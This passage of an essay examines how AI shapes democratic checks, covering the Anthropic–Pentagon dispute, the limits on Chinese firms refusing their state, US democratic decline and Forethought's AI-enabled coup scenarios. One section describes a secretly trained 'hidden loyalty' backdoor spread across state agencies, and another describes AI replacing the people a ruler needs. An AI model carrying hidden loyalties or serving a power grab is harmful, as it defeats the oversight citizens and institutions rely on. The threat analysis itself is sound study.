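Lin protected the company quickly, suspending the ban, the boycott and the first label on 26 March, 27 days after Trump announced the ban. The government had complied for five months by the time of her final ruling. The appeals court was less willing to interfere in wartime, and in April it declined to suspend the label issued under the 2018 law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the order, in which the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm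 to a single private company" against interfering with military purchasing during a conflict.

The lawsuits were about the supplier's rights, so neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing. Americans who feared surveillance were not parties to the suits, and would struggle to bring their own case without proof of being watched.

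Publicity helped Anthropic win support, but the Pentagon used it as a reason to distrust the company. The punishment also frightened other businesses. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask about the risks of working with it, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. A company with less money and a less famous chief executive might reasonably accept the Pentagon's terms without the public ever hearing about it.

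Congress did the least. It could have written Anthropic's two limits into law or rejected them, but it had done neither when the appeals court ruled. This inaction also weakens the Pentagon's democratic argument, because elected representatives hadn't really decided the question. Voters could not respond until the midterm elections in November, more than eight months after the ban, when they had many other issues to consider.

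This is one dispute with an unusual company, which says that dropping the two limits would betray its founding purpose. It can't show how often other suppliers quietly give way, or what the Pentagon does with the AI it obtains. It also happened in a country that V-Dem had just stopped classifying as a liberal democracy. If the checks look weak here, that might be because democratic checks on AI are weak, or because American democracy had already lost some of its checks.

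### Whether a Chinese company could refuse

No Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused a request from the police or the army. These companies may never want to refuse, or they may refuse privately, and outsiders can't tell which.

Chinese law gives companies little room to object. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when the police or state security services need data. Both laws require officials to follow legal procedures, which in theory gives a company grounds to object. But China's Administrative Litigation Law, which lets people sue government bodies, excludes acts of state in national defence and diplomacy. Even a company that found a way around this exclusion would face judges who answer to the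 Communist Party, so a lawsuit like Anthropic's would have been practically impossible in China.

Chinese companies sometimes resist the state on commercial matters. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to share customers' loan data with a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Days later the authorities halted the share sale of Ant Group, his financial company, which would have been the largest in history. Ma then stayed out of public view for about three months. Regulators had genuine concerns about Ant's lending, so the speech may not have been the only cause, and the same may be true of Amodei's statement and the Pentagon's label. But Amodei kept criticising the government and won one of his two cases, while Ant reorganised itself under the central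 bank's supervision.

The Chinese army can also get products from companies that say they don't supply it. In 2022 the Chinese robot maker Unitree joined the American company Boston Dynamics in pledging not to put weapons on its general-purpose robots. In 2024 Chinese soldiers displayed a rifle-carrying robot dog at an exercise in Cambodia, and observers identified it as a Unitree model. Unitree said it doesn't sell to the military.

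Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer refuse anyone access to them. The licence on DeepSeek's early models forbade military use, but since 2025 DeepSeek has released its main models under a standard licence with no such limit, so the Chinese army can download them without asking. American companies' models are exposed too. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama model, whose licence also forbade military use.

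The American government can also compel companies in secret. In 2008 Yahoo challenged an order to hand over users' messages without individual warrants. It lost in a closed court, after the government had threatened it with fines of $250,000 a day, and the public learned the details only in 2014. The two countries therefore differ most when a dispute becomes public. Anthropic's dispute became public because it concerned a contract, and the company could legally publish its position.

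### Whether the developer's country stays democratic

In their 2026 report on democracy, Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for more than 50 years. The country's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell by about a quarter in 2025, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st. The fall returned the score to about its level in 1965, the year the Voting Rights Act gave most Black people in the South an effective right to vote.

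Congress's ability to constrain the president fell the most. Trump signed more than 200 executive orders in 2025, dismissed many of the officials who investigate misconduct inside agencies, and withheld money that Congress had approved. Ratings for civil rights, equality before the law and freedom of expression also fell. The ratings for elections barely changed, partly because V-Dem's experts assess many aspects of elections only in election years. The United States therefore remains an electoral democracy on this scale.

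These are expert judgements, and a shared mood among experts can influence them. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in 2024 that more objective signs, such as how often governments lose elections, showed little democratic decline worldwide. But their data end before Trump's second term, and some of the evidence on the United States doesn't depend on expert ratings. For example, Lin's finding that the government punished a company for its speech rests on emails and official posts.

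The usual outcome of such a decline is less certain. In *How Democracies Prevail* (2021), Vanessa Boese and colleagues found that only about one in five democracies that began to slide towards autocracy since 1900 avoided a breakdown. Later work by V-Dem researchers is more hopeful, finding that about half of all such declines since 1900 eventually reversed, often after a breakdown. Hungary could be starting another reversal, after voters removed their government in April 2026. Rich, long-established democracies used to be almost immune, but there are too few recent cases to say whether they still are.

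Amodei's plan depends on the leading country staying democratic for as long as its lead matters. The risk is small if the lead is brief. But if AI makes the lead permanent, as he fears it could for an autocracy, a democracy that wins and later decays would leave an autocratic government with the same tools. He recognises this, so he wants laws against governments abusing AI at home before the technology arrives.

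### How AI could replace the people rulers need

Late on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and some officers ignored orders to drag lawmakers out. Citizens blocked the entrances while 190 lawmakers got inside and voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours. The Constitutional Court later removed Yoon from office, and credited the citizens and the soldiers' half-hearted conduct with making the vote possible. The vote and the court ruling mattered, but they depended on soldiers choosing not to carry out their orders.

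Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think AI could remove this protection. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a British research organisation, they identify three dangers:

- **Loyalty to one person.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them personally, so that nobody is left to refuse.
- **Hidden loyalty.** Someone at a developer, or a spy, could secretly train AI to serve them. If the army and other agencies then adopted copies of it, they would all contain the same flaw.
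- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves, and use it to plan strategy, make weapons or carry out cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plot needs 100 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing or refusing it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If AI cuts the number to 10, the chance falls to 10%. Real plotters choose loyal people, so both chances could be lower, but a smaller plot would still be much less likely to be exposed or refused.

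*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how democratic checks could weaken more slowly, without anyone plotting it. Governments look after citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work and taxes on the companies that run it fund the state, a government loses less when its people strike, emigrate or refuse to serve. Elections might continue, but politicians would have less reason to fear the public between them. States that live on oil revenue give a rough idea of the result, but it isn't inevitable, since Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

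Both arguments apply to democracies and autocracies, but not equally. In an autocracy, soldiers who disobey orders may be the only check left. A democracy has other checks, which AI could make harder to enforce while leaving them legally in place. There is little evidence so far. Nobody has carried out a coup with AI, and the closest measurement is that Chinese police forces hired fewer people after buying facial recognition.

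### What could offset this

AI will probably replace the people a government needs for surveillance and planning well before it replaces those it needs to use force. AI agents already do much of the work of programmers and analysts, so a government could soon need fewer people to read messages or plan operations. It would still need people to occupy a parliament building until robots could do it reliably. That gap could last years, and democracies could use the time to pass laws.

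AI also creates problems for autocrats. Eddie Yang, a political scientist, has found that repression spoils the data an autocrat's AI learns from. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so a system trained on their posts gets worse at spotting dissent. Data from freer countries can help fill the gap, which means an autocrat's software partly depends on other people's freedom of speech. This adds to the trade-off between false alarms and missed organisers that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, but neither problem protected people in Xinjiang.

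Citizens can use AI too. When the government arrested journalists after Venezuela's disputed 2024 election, a group of news organisations had two AI-generated presenters read their reports so that no reporter had to appear on camera. Cheap translation, legal advice and help with documents also make it easier for people to challenge officials. But although the presenters protected reporters, the Venezuelan government stayed in power, and a state that controls the internet can block its critics' tools while keeping its own.

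Forethought's most direct remedy is for AI itself to refuse unlawful orders. If AI replaces soldiers and officials, developers could train it to obey the law rather than a particular leader, and outsiders could check it for hidden loyalties before a government adopts it. Anthropic's guidance for its general models already tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic's specialised military models may follow different rules.

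This remedy requires a government to buy AI that can refuse its orders. The Pentagon didn't want that from Anthropic, and its worry that a model might stop working in the middle of a battle is reasonable. But the appeals court's ruling lets the secretary treat a developer's power to shape its model as a security risk, even when the developer means well. Unless the full court changes that, a company that trains its AI to refuse unlawful orders could face the same label as Anthropic, even if it tells the Pentagon openly.
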